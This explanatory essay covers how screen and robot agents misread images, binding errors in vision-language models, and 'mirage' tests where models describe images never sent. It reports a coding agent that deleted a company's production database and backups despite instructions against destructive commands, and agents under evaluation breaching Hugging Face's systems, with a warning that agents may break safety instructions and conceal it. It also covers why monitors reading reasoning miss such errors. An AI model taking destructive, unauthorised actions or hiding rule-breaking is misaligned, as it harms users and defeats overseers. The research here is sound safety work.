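# Alignment risks from AI agents that act on misread observations

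## How agents that see can act on something that is not there

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses actions as well as words. Many agents now work from images. A screen agent operates a computer or a website by looking at its screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Both act on the model's interpretation of an image, which is sometimes wrong. The agent may then delete a file or pick up an object based on something that was never in the image.

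AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Its everyday methods were developed for text conversations. Misreading a picture is a different sort of fault, because the request may be harmless and the agent's goal may be exactly what the user intended. Whether these methods still help depends on how an agent uses a picture to decide what to click.

### From picture to action

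Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who let Claude models operate a desktop, describes the loop for a screen agent. The developer's application sends the user's request to the model, which has no direct access to the computer. The model replies with an action, such as taking a screenshot, and the application performs it and returns the image. The model then replies with another action, perhaps a left click at the pixel coordinate [512, 742], and the loop continues until the model stops requesting actions.

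Each image is an observation, which is what the agent receives about the world at one step, and observations leave things out. For example, Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) mentions dropdown menus that the operating system draws outside the browser's image, so the model cannot see the menu it needs.

A robot runs through the same cycle. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot arm told to pick up a red block and place it in a bowl. The model receives camera images, often with the positions of the arm's joints, and outputs the next movement. Some models output a series of movements from a single observation. Similarly, Claude models operating a computer can return a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot as one batch. The click and the typing are then both based on the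 old screenshot.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces of words represented as lists of numbers. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, treats an image in much the same way. An encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. An adapter then converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words, so the model can process the image tokens together with the tokens of the instruction. Li and colleagues explain that in a robot, a last component turns the result into movements.

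Screenshots can lose detail both before they reach the model and inside it. Applications usually shrink a large screenshot before sending it, and Anthropic calculates that a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display ends up about 5 pixels wide at a common working size. According to Google's *Vision understanding*, a guide to its Gemma models, the model averages each three-by-three block of neighbouring patches into one, so 280 tokens represent up to 2,520 patches. OpenAI also feeds images to its models as patches after resizing, with a limit of 30,000 per image. The text a model produces does not show which details survived.

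### Two rows and five ways to delete the wrong one

Suppose a company manages its databases in a web console, which lists them in a table with two rows. The upper row is "production", the live system that customers use, and the lower row is "staging", a copy that engineers use to test changes. Each row ends with a small bin icon. A user asks a screen agent to delete the staging row.

Which bin belongs to staging is an action-critical fact, meaning a fact about the observation that would change whether the action should go ahead if it were false. The agent can misidentify the bin, or identify it correctly and still act wrongly, in at least five ways.

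An agent can invent an interface element. Suppose a short window shows only the production row. The model reports a staging row, perhaps because the instruction mentioned one, and clicks the only bin on the screen, which belongs to the production row. This is a perceptual hallucination, in which the model reports something the observation does not contain. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade screen agents, counts invented interface elements among perception errors, along with misread text and overlooked loading signs.

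An agent can misread a string on the screen. Suppose a console requires the row's identifier before deleting a row, and the staging row is 7f1b while the production row is 7f7b. An agent trying to delete the staging row could read the 1 as a 7, enter 7f7b, and delete the production row instead.

Misbinding is a subtler error, in which the model sees features that are really there but pairs them incorrectly. For example, it may see two names and two bins, and pair "staging" with production's bin. Anthropic lists similar-looking elements near the target as one likely cause of a model clicking the wrong thing entirely.

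An agent can read a screenshot correctly and still click the wrong thing, because the screen may change before it clicks. Suppose a colleague adds a row at the top of a table while the model is working out its click. Every other row moves down one place, and production is now where staging was. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports a gap of more than three seconds between screenshot and click for a desktop agent, which is long enough for this to happen. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe a harmless case on the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late, covers part of the page, and can catch a click that the agent meant for the text beneath.

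Finally, the agent can choose the right target but miss it. The model correctly picks out the lower bin but gives a coordinate a few pixels too high. This is a failure of grounding, the step that links a description such as "the staging row's bin" to the right place in the image. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) call an error a grounding failure only when the model names the correct target in its written reasoning. If the model names a different target, they look for the error in what it saw or planned.

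A perception error, strictly, is a false belief about the current observation. The invented row, the misread identifier and the wrong pairing fit this definition, but the stale screenshot and the missed click do not, because the model read its picture correctly in both. They are grouped together here because they cause the same harm and leave the same record. For example, an agent trying to delete staging can click the same pixel on production's bin icon whether it paired that icon with the wrong environment or aimed at staging's icon and missed.

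### Misreading, bad reasoning and bad goals

In a reasoning error, the agent sees the screen correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. It reads both rows, notices that nobody has edited "production" for a month, and decides that this must be the disposable one. A real accident in April 2026 resembles a reasoning error more than a misreading. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment of PocketOS, a software company. The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database.

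Misreading an observation is different from having a bad goal. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) presents a scientific panel's findings on a breach of Hugging Face's systems by agents under evaluation at OpenAI. The panel names three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. It finds all three in that incident, and warns that current training can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did. An agent that deletes production while trying to delete staging has nothing to conceal.

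These categories are harder to separate in a log than in their definitions. An agent can misread the screen at the third step, reason soundly from that mistake, and fail only at the ninth. *CUADebug* (2026), which covers the diagnosis of such failures, therefore tells annotators to work backwards to the earliest mistake that caused the rest. Even so, *HalluClear* (2026) notes that the types often occur together.

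Evidence conflicts on how much perception contributes to agents' failures. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 1,287 steps on JD, a shopping app dense with prices and ratings. Only one step had a reading error, and nearly all the failures came from reasoning. Choi and colleagues, who counted whole tasks instead of steps, reported a 73.1% rate of misread screens for GPT-5.4-mini on the desktop benchmark OSWorld.

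The different units do not fully explain the gap, because at one error in 1,287 steps, a 50-step task would contain a misreading only about 4% of the time. The rest probably comes from the choice of model and from what each team counted. Copying a price off a clean display is easier than telling whether a menu is open, and Choi and colleagues used an AI judge whose category includes some mistaken inferences about the screen. The JD audit is good evidence that strong agents read plain numbers well, but it provides little evidence about whether they can tell which bin goes with which row.

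### Why good intentions do not show the error

The mathematics of the loop makes the problem easy to see. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, write *s* for the true state of the world, *b* for the agent's belief about it and *g* for the goal. In simplified form:

- plan = Φ(*b*, *g*)
- action = E(*b*, plan)
- next state depends on *s* and the action

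The agent chooses an action based on its belief *b*, but the consequences depend on the actual state *s*. Even a perfect goal *g* doesn't correct a mistaken belief. If *b* swaps the two bins, a better-motivated agent will delete production just as surely as a careless one.

An overseer who reads only the agent's text and actions cannot tell that the click is wrong. Before acting, the agent writes that it will delete the staging row, then it clicks at some coordinate. It writes the same sentence when the click is right, because the sentence states only the goal, which is fine. The coordinate means nothing without the screenshot. A model that writes more might add that it is using the upper bin, but an overseer would have to compare that remark with the image to notice the mistake.

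The error may also go unnoticed afterwards. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded without checking the results. According to Lin and colleagues, one difference between agents and chatbots is that an agent's false belief passes into its memory and later steps, while a chatbot's mistake usually affects only one answer.

Four text-only alignment techniques, safety methods that developers worked out on text conversations, meet this problem from different sides.

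- Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. "Delete the staging row" is a perfectly good request, so there is nothing to decline.
- Training from human preferences has people compare a model's outputs and rewards the kind they prefer. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which such feedback made models more convincing to evaluators and no more correct.
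- Reading the model's written reasoning means that a person or another program inspects its working for signs of trouble. The working contains the model's account of the image, which is the thing in doubt.
- Asking for confirmation makes the agent pause before a consequential step until the user approves. If the question is "Delete staging?", the user will say yes, and the click will still go to production.

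Anthropic tells developers to place the confirmation check before each action in a batch, because one batch can complete a multistep operation within a single turn. An alternative to all four is an external check, in which a component that does not rely on the agent's reading of the observation tests the proposed action. In the example, the console could report which row the chosen bin would delete.

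### What decides how bad it gets

Whether a stray click is a nuisance or a disaster depends largely on the agent's authority. With a login that can only view the table, the click does nothing. At PocketOS, access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach across environments, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Bengio and colleagues list permissions, access and the importance of the connected systems as factors in how severe a loss of control would be. The same three factors affect how much damage an honest mistake can do.

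It also matters whether the action can be reversed. The hosting provider's interface let a single call erase the PocketOS volume, which also held the backups, without confirmation. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Chandler reports that the agent had been instructed not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless asked. Such an instruction would give even less protection against a misread screen, because an agent that mistakes production for staging thinks it was asked to run the command. Reversibility matters even more for robots. Li and colleagues observe that a content filter cannot correct a misapplied surgical tool after the fact.

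Agents running on the same model may all misread the same icon after a redesign, whereas human operators tend to make different mistakes at different times. A second copy of the model, used as a checker, may also misread the icon. Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility of such correlated failures but add that evidence from deployed systems is still limited. For now, the possibility is a reason to be cautious about using a model to check itself.

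### Alignment, reliability or security?

Researchers disagree about what kind of problem this is. Bengio and colleagues treat such failures as reliability challenges, under the heading of risks from malfunctions. Their examples include hallucination and the misclassification of images when lighting or context shifts. They discuss misalignment in a separate section on loss of control, and deliberate attacks in a separate box. The reasoning is that a reliable system functions as its developer or user intends, and a system that misreads a screen does not. Explaining that failure does not require supposing that the system has a conflicting goal.

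The case for calling it an alignment problem rests on behaviour. The user wanted one row removed and the agent removed another, so the action departed from the user's intention, whatever the agent's goals were. OpenAI reasoned in roughly this way when it grouped the mistakes of its screen agent Operator under misalignment. Bengio and colleagues describe misaligned systems in one place as having goals that conflict with people's intentions, and in another as having a propensity to *behave* in ways that conflict with them. A model that regularly confuses neighbouring rows fits only the second, broader description, but that description also covers many ordinary software bugs.

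Jiang and colleagues see the stale screenshot as a security problem, because whoever controls a web page can change it after the agent takes a screenshot and before it clicks, without breaking into the agent or the browser. This argument is convincing for agents on the open web. It is much weaker for a misread identifier in a company's own console, where there may be no adversary.

The cause is best described as a reliability problem, but that description is a poor guide to the remedy if it leads developers to settle for a good average. An agent that clicks correctly 999 times in 1,000 may still have deleted a production system with the one wrong click. Security researchers test the specific action just before the agent takes it, which addresses the danger better, even when no one is attacking.

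## Experiments in which models attach a feature to the wrong object

People make this mistake too. In 1982 the psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt described illusory conjunctions, in which someone who briefly sees a green square and a red circle reports a red square, combining the color of one object with the shape of the other.

Treisman had already proposed an explanation with Garry Gelade in 1980. On their account, the visual system registers simple features such as colour and orientation everywhere at once, but joining them into objects takes attention, which goes to one object at a time. Search experiments support this. People find a red T among black Ts about as quickly when there are many letters as when there are few. When the other letters are red Ls and black Ts, neither colour nor shape alone picks out the target, and each extra letter slows the search. In a public set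 of human trials used in *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026), each extra item in such a search added about 9 milliseconds when the target was present and 26 when it was absent. People who have no time to go through the items one by one start to attach features to the wrong objects.

Psychologists call the task of keeping each feature with its own object the binding problem.

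### Why adding features together loses the pairing

Small vectors show where the problem comes from. Suppose a system has one code for each feature:

- red = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- blue = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- square = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- circle = (0, 0, 0, 1)

Suppose also that it represents a scene by adding up the codes of everything in it. Then:

- red square and blue circle: red + square + blue + circle = (1, 1, 1, 1)
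- blue square and red circle: blue + square + red + circle = (1, 1, 1, 1)

The two scenes get the same code, so no later component can distinguish them. Adding codes for "left" and "right" to the sum does not help, because the two sums are still equal if the square is on the left in both scenes.

The obvious alternative is to use one number for each combination, in the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle. The first scene is then (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second (0, 1, 1, 0), so the two can be told apart. But the list grows quickly. With eight colours and eight shapes, shared features need 16 numbers and combinations need 64. Adding eight sizes and eight textures raises these to 32 and 4,096. In general, for *k* attributes with *n* values each, shared features need *kn* numbers and combinations need *n* to the power *k*.

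Using a separate code for every combination of features has a second drawback, which Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) stress in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*. A system with shared features can apply what it learns about red triangles to other red things, while a system with separate codes cannot. They conclude that binding errors are, oddly, a good sign, because a model with separate codes would not make them. They also warn that extra training on crowded scenes might remove the errors only by making the model lose this ability to generalise.

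Vision-language models keep their patch tokens separate instead of adding them into one vector, so the pairing of each feature with its object can be preserved. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) measured how much this separation matters. They drew scenes with one small target, such as a purple triangle, among 10 to 50 other objects, some of which shared its colour or its shape. An image encoder turned each scene into patch tokens, and a small classifier had to name the target's colour and shape. They then swapped the target's colour or shape with another object's, which leaves the total amount of each colour and shape unchanged, and counted a success only if the classifier was right on both the original and the swapped scene.

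The classifier was right at most 3.5% of the time when it used a single vector for the whole image, compared with 2.8% for guessing. When it learned to pick out the relevant patches before averaging, it was right 93.5% of the time. These results support the vector argument. The result was much weaker for ordinary photographs, where the researchers asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind. The classifier got 17% of pairs right by picking out patches and only 33% even when it averaged over exactly the right region, so pooling is not the only difficulty there.

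### Measuring binding in bits

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define binding as a quantity of information. Let *O* be a list that records, for every possible object (red square, red circle and so on), whether the scene contains it. Let *Z* be the model's internal representation of the scene. The binding information in *Z* is

*I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)*

Here *H(O)* is the uncertainty, in bits, about which objects are present, and *H(O | Z)* is the uncertainty that remains once *Z* is known. Part of this information comes from knowing which colours and shapes occur somewhere in the scene. To remove that part, the researchers subtract *I(F; Z)*, where *F* is the list of features present.

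They estimate the remaining uncertainty by training a probe, a small separate network that predicts from *Z* whether each object is present. A poor probe can make this estimate too high but not too low, so the figure for binding information is a lower bound.

Their test scenes held 18 objects drawn from eight colours and eight shapes, with 39.9 bits to recover. Their best probe recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%) from the one token that the image encoder DINOv2-Large uses to summarise the image, and a probe recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the full set of patch tokens. The summary token held some pairings, but a probe that could only add weighted numbers found 0.3 bits beyond what the features explained, while one that could also multiply pairs of numbers found 12.5 bits.

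If other encoders are similar, the information about which colour goes with which shape mostly reaches the language model. Huang and colleagues caution that the model may never use information that a probe can decode.

### The first broad tests on general-purpose models

Lewis and colleagues asked in 2022 whether CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, binds concepts. Campbell and colleagues went further by running several classic psychology experiments on GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

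One experiment tested visual search with 4 to 50 distractors. When the target had a colour of its own, every model scored perfectly regardless of the number of distractors. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number rose. The drop looks like the human pattern, but it is weaker evidence of illusory conjunctions than that resemblance suggests. A model that wrongly joined green to an L would report a target that was not there, whereas Wick found that nearly all the errors in a later version of the task were missed targets.

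Scene description is a better test. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in a picture of 10 to 15 two-dimensional shapes or 8 to 12 three-dimensional ones. The researchers varied the number of "feature triplets", meaning sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model might wrongly report a yellow X. The more triplets a scene had, the less accurate its description was. The number of objects also affected accuracy, but it did not explain the whole effect.

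In a third experiment, the models counted objects and did worst when all the objects had the same colour and shape. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference as well, which may be right. But a model cannot attach a feature to the wrong object when all the objects have the same features, so the result concerns telling objects apart, not misbinding in the sense used here.

A simple remedy was to show three pairs of objects as three separate images instead of one. This raised GPT-4v's accuracy at naming all the features from 85% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 already scored 100% with everything in one image, so at least one model could handle six objects at once even in 2024.

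### How a model uses position to keep objects apart

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for the mechanism inside Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model. The model passes tokens through a stack of layers, in which components called attention heads determine which tokens each token draws information from. The researchers showed the model a grid of coloured shapes with a caption describing all but one, and the model had to describe the remaining shape.

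In the middle layers, around the 19th, the model's internal state reflected where the missing object was. A few layers later it reflected the object's colour and shape. The model apparently locates the object first and then retrieves the features at that location. The researchers call the code for the location a position ID. It can lead to any object and contains no information about the object itself.

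To test this, the researchers swapped the position codes of two objects in the layers where retrieval takes place, then asked the model for the colour of one object. The model gave the other object's colour, with efficacy scores between 93% and 99%. The swap deliberately caused misbinding, in which the model retrieves a colour that is in the image but from the wrong place.

The same mechanism accounts for part of the errors that arise naturally. Position codes were weaker when the objects in a scene shared colours and shapes. In a grid of nine objects, accuracy was 99% when the objects were distinctive and 89% when they shared features. With 16 objects, it was 79% and 59%. When the researchers replaced the weak position codes with average ones from the distinctive scenes, accuracy on the shared-feature scenes rose to 94% with nine objects and 70% with 16, closing about half the gap. This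 is good causal evidence for one model and one kind of picture. The researchers could not explain why shared features weaken the position codes, and the cause of the other half of the gap is still unknown.

### Interference, and pointing at objects one by one

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examines interference in the later Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers first tested whether the model reuses a feature's code across objects or has a separate code for each combination of features. They showed it single objects, such as a red L or a green T, and compared its internal codes for them. If the model reuses codes, its code for a red L should resemble its code for a red T more than its code for a green T. If each combination has a separate code, the red L's code should resemble neither. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected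 from reused codes and 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate ones. LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 also fitted the reused-code pattern better.

They then gave the model scenes of 50 objects and measured where its attention went during a search. Among the distractors, the model attended mainly to those that shared the target's colour or shape. This pattern would be expected if overlapping codes cause the errors, but it does not by itself prove that the stray attention produced the wrong answers.

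Treisman's account suggests a remedy, making the model take objects one at a time. The researchers trained one copy of the model to answer directly and another to list the objects before answering, writing each one's coordinates and then its shape and colour. Both copies learned the training task almost perfectly. For search, the training scenes held a single target and the test scenes held up to 50. Only the copy that listed the objects coped with the extra targets, even though more targets should make the task easier. For counting, the researchers trained with up to 10 objects and tested with 11 to 15. The copy that answered directly fell to 0% accuracy on the larger counts, while the copy that listed the objects generalised well.

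Training the model to write dots in place of coordinates, or to describe each object before locating it, worked less well. The original model counted very poorly when asked to point without being trained to. On photographs, the model trained to point generalised better than the comparison model, but both struggled even with the numbers of objects they had trained on. The researchers conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors. The evidence is strong for synthetic search and counting, but neither task directly measures how often the model assigns a colour to the wrong object.

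Pointing also affects whether a perception error can be found by reading a model's reasoning. In Molmo-7B, which was trained to point, the coordinates in the text closely matched the place the model was attending to. When the researchers swapped in the attention pattern for another object, the written coordinates tended to change with it. A written coordinate is therefore some evidence of where the model was attending, unlike a sentence such as "I will use the bin for staging".

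### Teaching with near-miss answers

Another remedy is to train on hard negatives, which are wrong answers that differ from the right one in one detail, such as "left of" instead of "right of". The training pushes the model to score the right answer above the wrong ones, much as preference training does. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, tested what models learn from this training.

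The study used 2,860 multiple-choice questions about position, colour, number and parts, and three open models: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics2. In the first attempt, about 97% of the token positions scored in training were image placeholders instead of words of the answer, and both LLaVA models got worse on outside tests. Chodavarapu corrected the scoring error and ran the experiment again.

The corrected training improved accuracy on spatial relations in CV-Bench, an independent benchmark, by very different amounts: from 57.6% to 60.8% for LLaVA-1.5, from 62.8% to 85.9% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 63.8% to 69.8% for Idefics2. Most of the gain depended on having spatial questions in the training set. About two-thirds of LLaVA-NeXT's gain carried over to direction words that had appeared in training only as wrong answers, so that model had learned more than a few phrases.

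Colour questions are the closest match to the red square and blue circle, and training did not measurably improve the results on them. LLaVA-1.5 went from 73.3% to 72.4%, and LLaVA-NeXT stayed at 79.0%. The hard negatives also seem to have contributed little, since LLaVA-1.5 did about as well when trained on the right answers alone as when trained to contrast them with wrong ones.

Training against one kind of perception error also made LLaVA-1.5 more likely to report objects that were not in the picture, a side effect that matters more for agents. The model was tested on whether particular objects were present. Half of them were, and the absent ones were chosen to be tempting. It answered "yes" 43% of the time before training and 62% afterwards. All three models are small by current standards, so the result is a warning about the method but is weak evidence of how much a larger model would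 gain from it.

### Do newer models still misbind?

The best models mostly do not attach colours to the wrong letters. In June 2026, Wick repeated the search for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters on the screen, GPT-4o and o4-mini were close to chance, at 50% and 54%, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored 98%. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more reasoning tokens for each extra letter, which resembles the extra time people take. Opus 4.8 was just as accurate but wrote almost nothing, so a model can answer correctly without a long written search.

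In the same study, Wick showed Opus 4.8 displays of vertical bars and asked whether any bar was tilted. When none was, the model answered correctly in only 51 of 100 trials and reported a nonexistent tilted bar in the rest. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same displays. Opus 4.8's errors were perceptual hallucinations rather than misbinding, but they show that near-perfect binding does not guarantee accurate perception.

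Photographs are harder. For *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 524 images, each showing a row of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars, cups or people, and asked 9,580 questions like "What color is the leftmost car?" They counted a wrong answer as misbinding if it matched another object in the row. By that measure, Gemini-3.5-Flash misbound in 5.8% of all answers, Qwen3-VL-Plus in 9.3%, and the five open models in 13.7% to 34.0%. Some of these errors may be misread colours that happened to match a neighbour's, so the figures are probably a little high.

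Xu and colleagues emphasise that around 80% of the misbound answers came from an object next to the target. Most of their rows had three objects, and a model choosing at random between the two non-target objects would pick a neighbour two-thirds of the time. Across all row lengths, the figure would be about 60%. Neighbours do seem to interfere more than distant objects, but only moderately.

Two remedies that need no training had mixed results. Cropping the photograph to the target cut LLaVA-1.5's misbinding rate on the tested questions from 34.3% to 15.2%, but raised Gemini's from 7.2% to 9.0%. Asking the open models to list every object with its colour before answering helped InternVL3 but lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by more than 22 points. This agrees with the finding that models have to learn to go through objects one by one, and that instructing them to do so is not a reliable substitute.

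### From coloured shapes to tables, forms and shelves

Misbinding seems likely in tables, because they have many similar cells that differ mainly in position. *TABVERSE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about tables, reports that in many lookup errors, the model picks a plausible cell from the right column but the wrong row.

*TABVERSE* examined outputs from models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash. In *MERIT* (2026), which covers questions about images of tables, 167 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 405 errors were perceptual. The perceptual category includes values taken from the wrong row or column, but also misread cells and ignored colours.

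But a model can report a value from the wrong row without misbinding anything. In one case from *TableVista* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to find which of two rows held the lower number and then report another value from that row. It misread 11.8 as 15.8 in a simulated photograph, so it chose the other row and reported that row's value. From the answer alone, this error looks like a confusion between rows.

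Models make some of these errors even without an image. *ViTaB-A* (2026) asked models to cite the table cell that supports an answer, and they identified the correct row 1.3 to 2 times as often as the correct column. This gap appeared both with images of tables and with tables supplied as text. The wrong-row errors in lookup questions show the opposite pattern, which suggests that the task affects which mistake a model makes.

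Applying these findings to forms and shop shelves is an inference. A form often has several identical boxes, each belonging to the label beside it, and a shelf has rows of similar packages above their price tags. If a model relies on position codes that weaken when objects look alike, it should have trouble with both. The closest evidence for shelves comes from Xu and colleagues' tests with photographs, but these covered only colour and excluded tiny or heavily hidden objects, which are common on real shelves. Xu and colleagues suggest that such errors could lead a model to choose the wrong item in a shop or a robot to pick up the wrong object, but they did not measure this. Forms may be easier in one respect, because printed labels usually differ even when the boxes do not. But an agent that reads every label correctly still has to work out which box belongs to each one.

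## Tests that take the image away

In the binding experiments, the model mixed up the parts of a picture. A simpler experiment removes the picture. If the model gives the same answers without it, the picture cannot have mattered much. Researchers have removed images from test questions for trained models and from training examples, and in both cases surprisingly little changed.

### Describing pictures that nobody sent

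For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates, birds, circuit diagrams and satellite views. They call the set Phantom-0 because none of the questions comes with an image. A model should respond by pointing out that the image is missing.

The researchers counted a "mirage" when a model described the absent image without saying it was missing or expressing doubt. GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and related versions did this more than 60% of the time on average. Asked for a licence plate number, Gemini-3-Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, and each listed structures that supported its answer.

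A mirage is a perceptual hallucination in which the model invents the whole observation. Asadi and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to an observation it received.

Evaluators often tell a model to base its statements on the visual evidence, and this instruction raised the mirage rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. A line saying there was one attachment also raised the rate. Models noticed missing images more often in consumer apps than through the developer interface, which agents commonly use, but the attachment line removed that advantage.

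The rates may be a little high. The judge, GPT-5, checked only whether a response expressed doubt or mentioned the missing image, so a model that declined to answer for another reason would count as having a mirage. But judging from the published examples, the behaviour is almost certainly real and common.

The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, without providing any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma.

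### How much of a test score needs the picture

Benchmark scores would expose mirages if mirages led to wrong answers. Asadi and colleagues therefore tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six standard benchmarks of visual understanding, once with the images and once without. They measured the share of accuracy that survived:

*mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images*

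Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. They kept 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

Some of the accuracy without images comes from lucky guesses. MMMU-Pro has 1,730 questions on academic subjects, each with four options. GPT-5.1 answered 76.0% correctly with the images and 47.9% without them, which gives it a mirage score of 63%. Random guessing would get 25%, about a third of GPT-5.1's accuracy with images. GPT-5.1 kept about 45% of its above-chance accuracy when the images were removed, which is still a lot for a benchmark meant to exclude questions that a text-only model could solve.

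ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. It also wrote explanations of the X-rays it had never received, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

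The small model had learned what right answers on this benchmark tend to look like. Its success is a strong argument against the benchmark but weak evidence about whether larger models use X-rays when they have them.

In another run, the researchers added a sentence to the instructions telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

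Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two ways. When the prompt allows it to guess, it reasons cautiously from the wording of the question. When it responds as if it had an image, it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark and describes a picture that would make the most likely answer true. Gemini-3-Pro became more accurate when the prompt named the benchmark, which fits this account. But the evidence is indirect, as the researchers acknowledge, and a model that is allowed to guess might just put in less effort.

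Benchmark designers often look for questions that do not need an image by asking a model to guess the answers. Because of this gap, that method will miss some of them. Asadi and colleagues delete every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly when the image is removed without warning. About a quarter of the questions remained in each of three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The selection probably explains part of the drop, because it keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The cleaned benchmarks are useful for ranking models but do not measure how well any one model reads images.

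### Looking for mirages inside a model

An agent normally receives its screenshot, so it also matters whether a model can ignore an image it has been given. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) studies this in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct.

They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image, and non-mirage if, when given no image, the model said it could not answer. They also paraphrased each question four times and looked for cases where one wording led to a mirage and another did not, so that the two groups would cover the same images and topics. Then they trained probes to predict the label from the model's internal state while the image was present.

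On radiology questions, a simple probe of the models' internal states correctly predicted whether an answer depended on the image 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance was 50%. A classifier that saw only the words of the response was right 62% and 59% of the time. The internal states therefore contain some information about this dependence beyond what the wording reveals.

Another probe, which used the difference between the internal states with and without the image, reached 97% and 96%. These scores are less impressive than they look because the labels come from comparing the two responses, and when a model writes almost the same words twice, its internal states over those words will tend to be similar too.

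Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In "textual bias", the model answers from the question and ignores the image. In a "spurious image", it forms something like a false picture and answers from that. Their main evidence is that 98% of the mirage-like answers on the radiology benchmark concerned questions that seem to require the image, compared with roughly half on the other two benchmarks. If they are right, removing clues to the answer from the questions' text would help only with textual bias. They present the distinction as a hypothesis because they found correlations and did not alter the models' internal states to test for causes. They also found no trace of mirages in the vision encoder or the adapter, so any false picture probably forms later, inside the language model.

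### Can a monitor rely on the model's reasoning?

Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable differences between the visual descriptions that models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one. In both cases the model cited details and drew a sensible conclusion from them. A monitor that reads only an agent's reasoning and final answer therefore cannot tell whether the agent saw anything, even when the answer is correct.

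This seriously limits the method, but reasoning can still reveal a harmful plan, and a monitor that also has the image can check the reasoning against it. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports that when a model's reasoning contained no hallucinations, its final answer almost always contained none either. Checking the reasoning against the image should therefore catch most of the hallucinations that reach the answer.

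Some warning signs may also be detectable without the image. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined how uncertain models were about each next word while they reasoned. Given one response with a hallucination and one without, this uncertainty could be used to tell which was which about 79% of the time, and the length of the reasoning worked nearly as well. Uncertainty in the final answer did worse than chance. These signals could help a monitor decide which steps to inspect, but they are too weak to be the only basis for approving a deletion.

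Longer reasoning can also make a model rely less on the image. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models trained for extended reasoning with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. The reasoning models hallucinated more on perception tests, at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They gave less attention to the image and more to the instruction, and this shift grew as the reasoning got longer.

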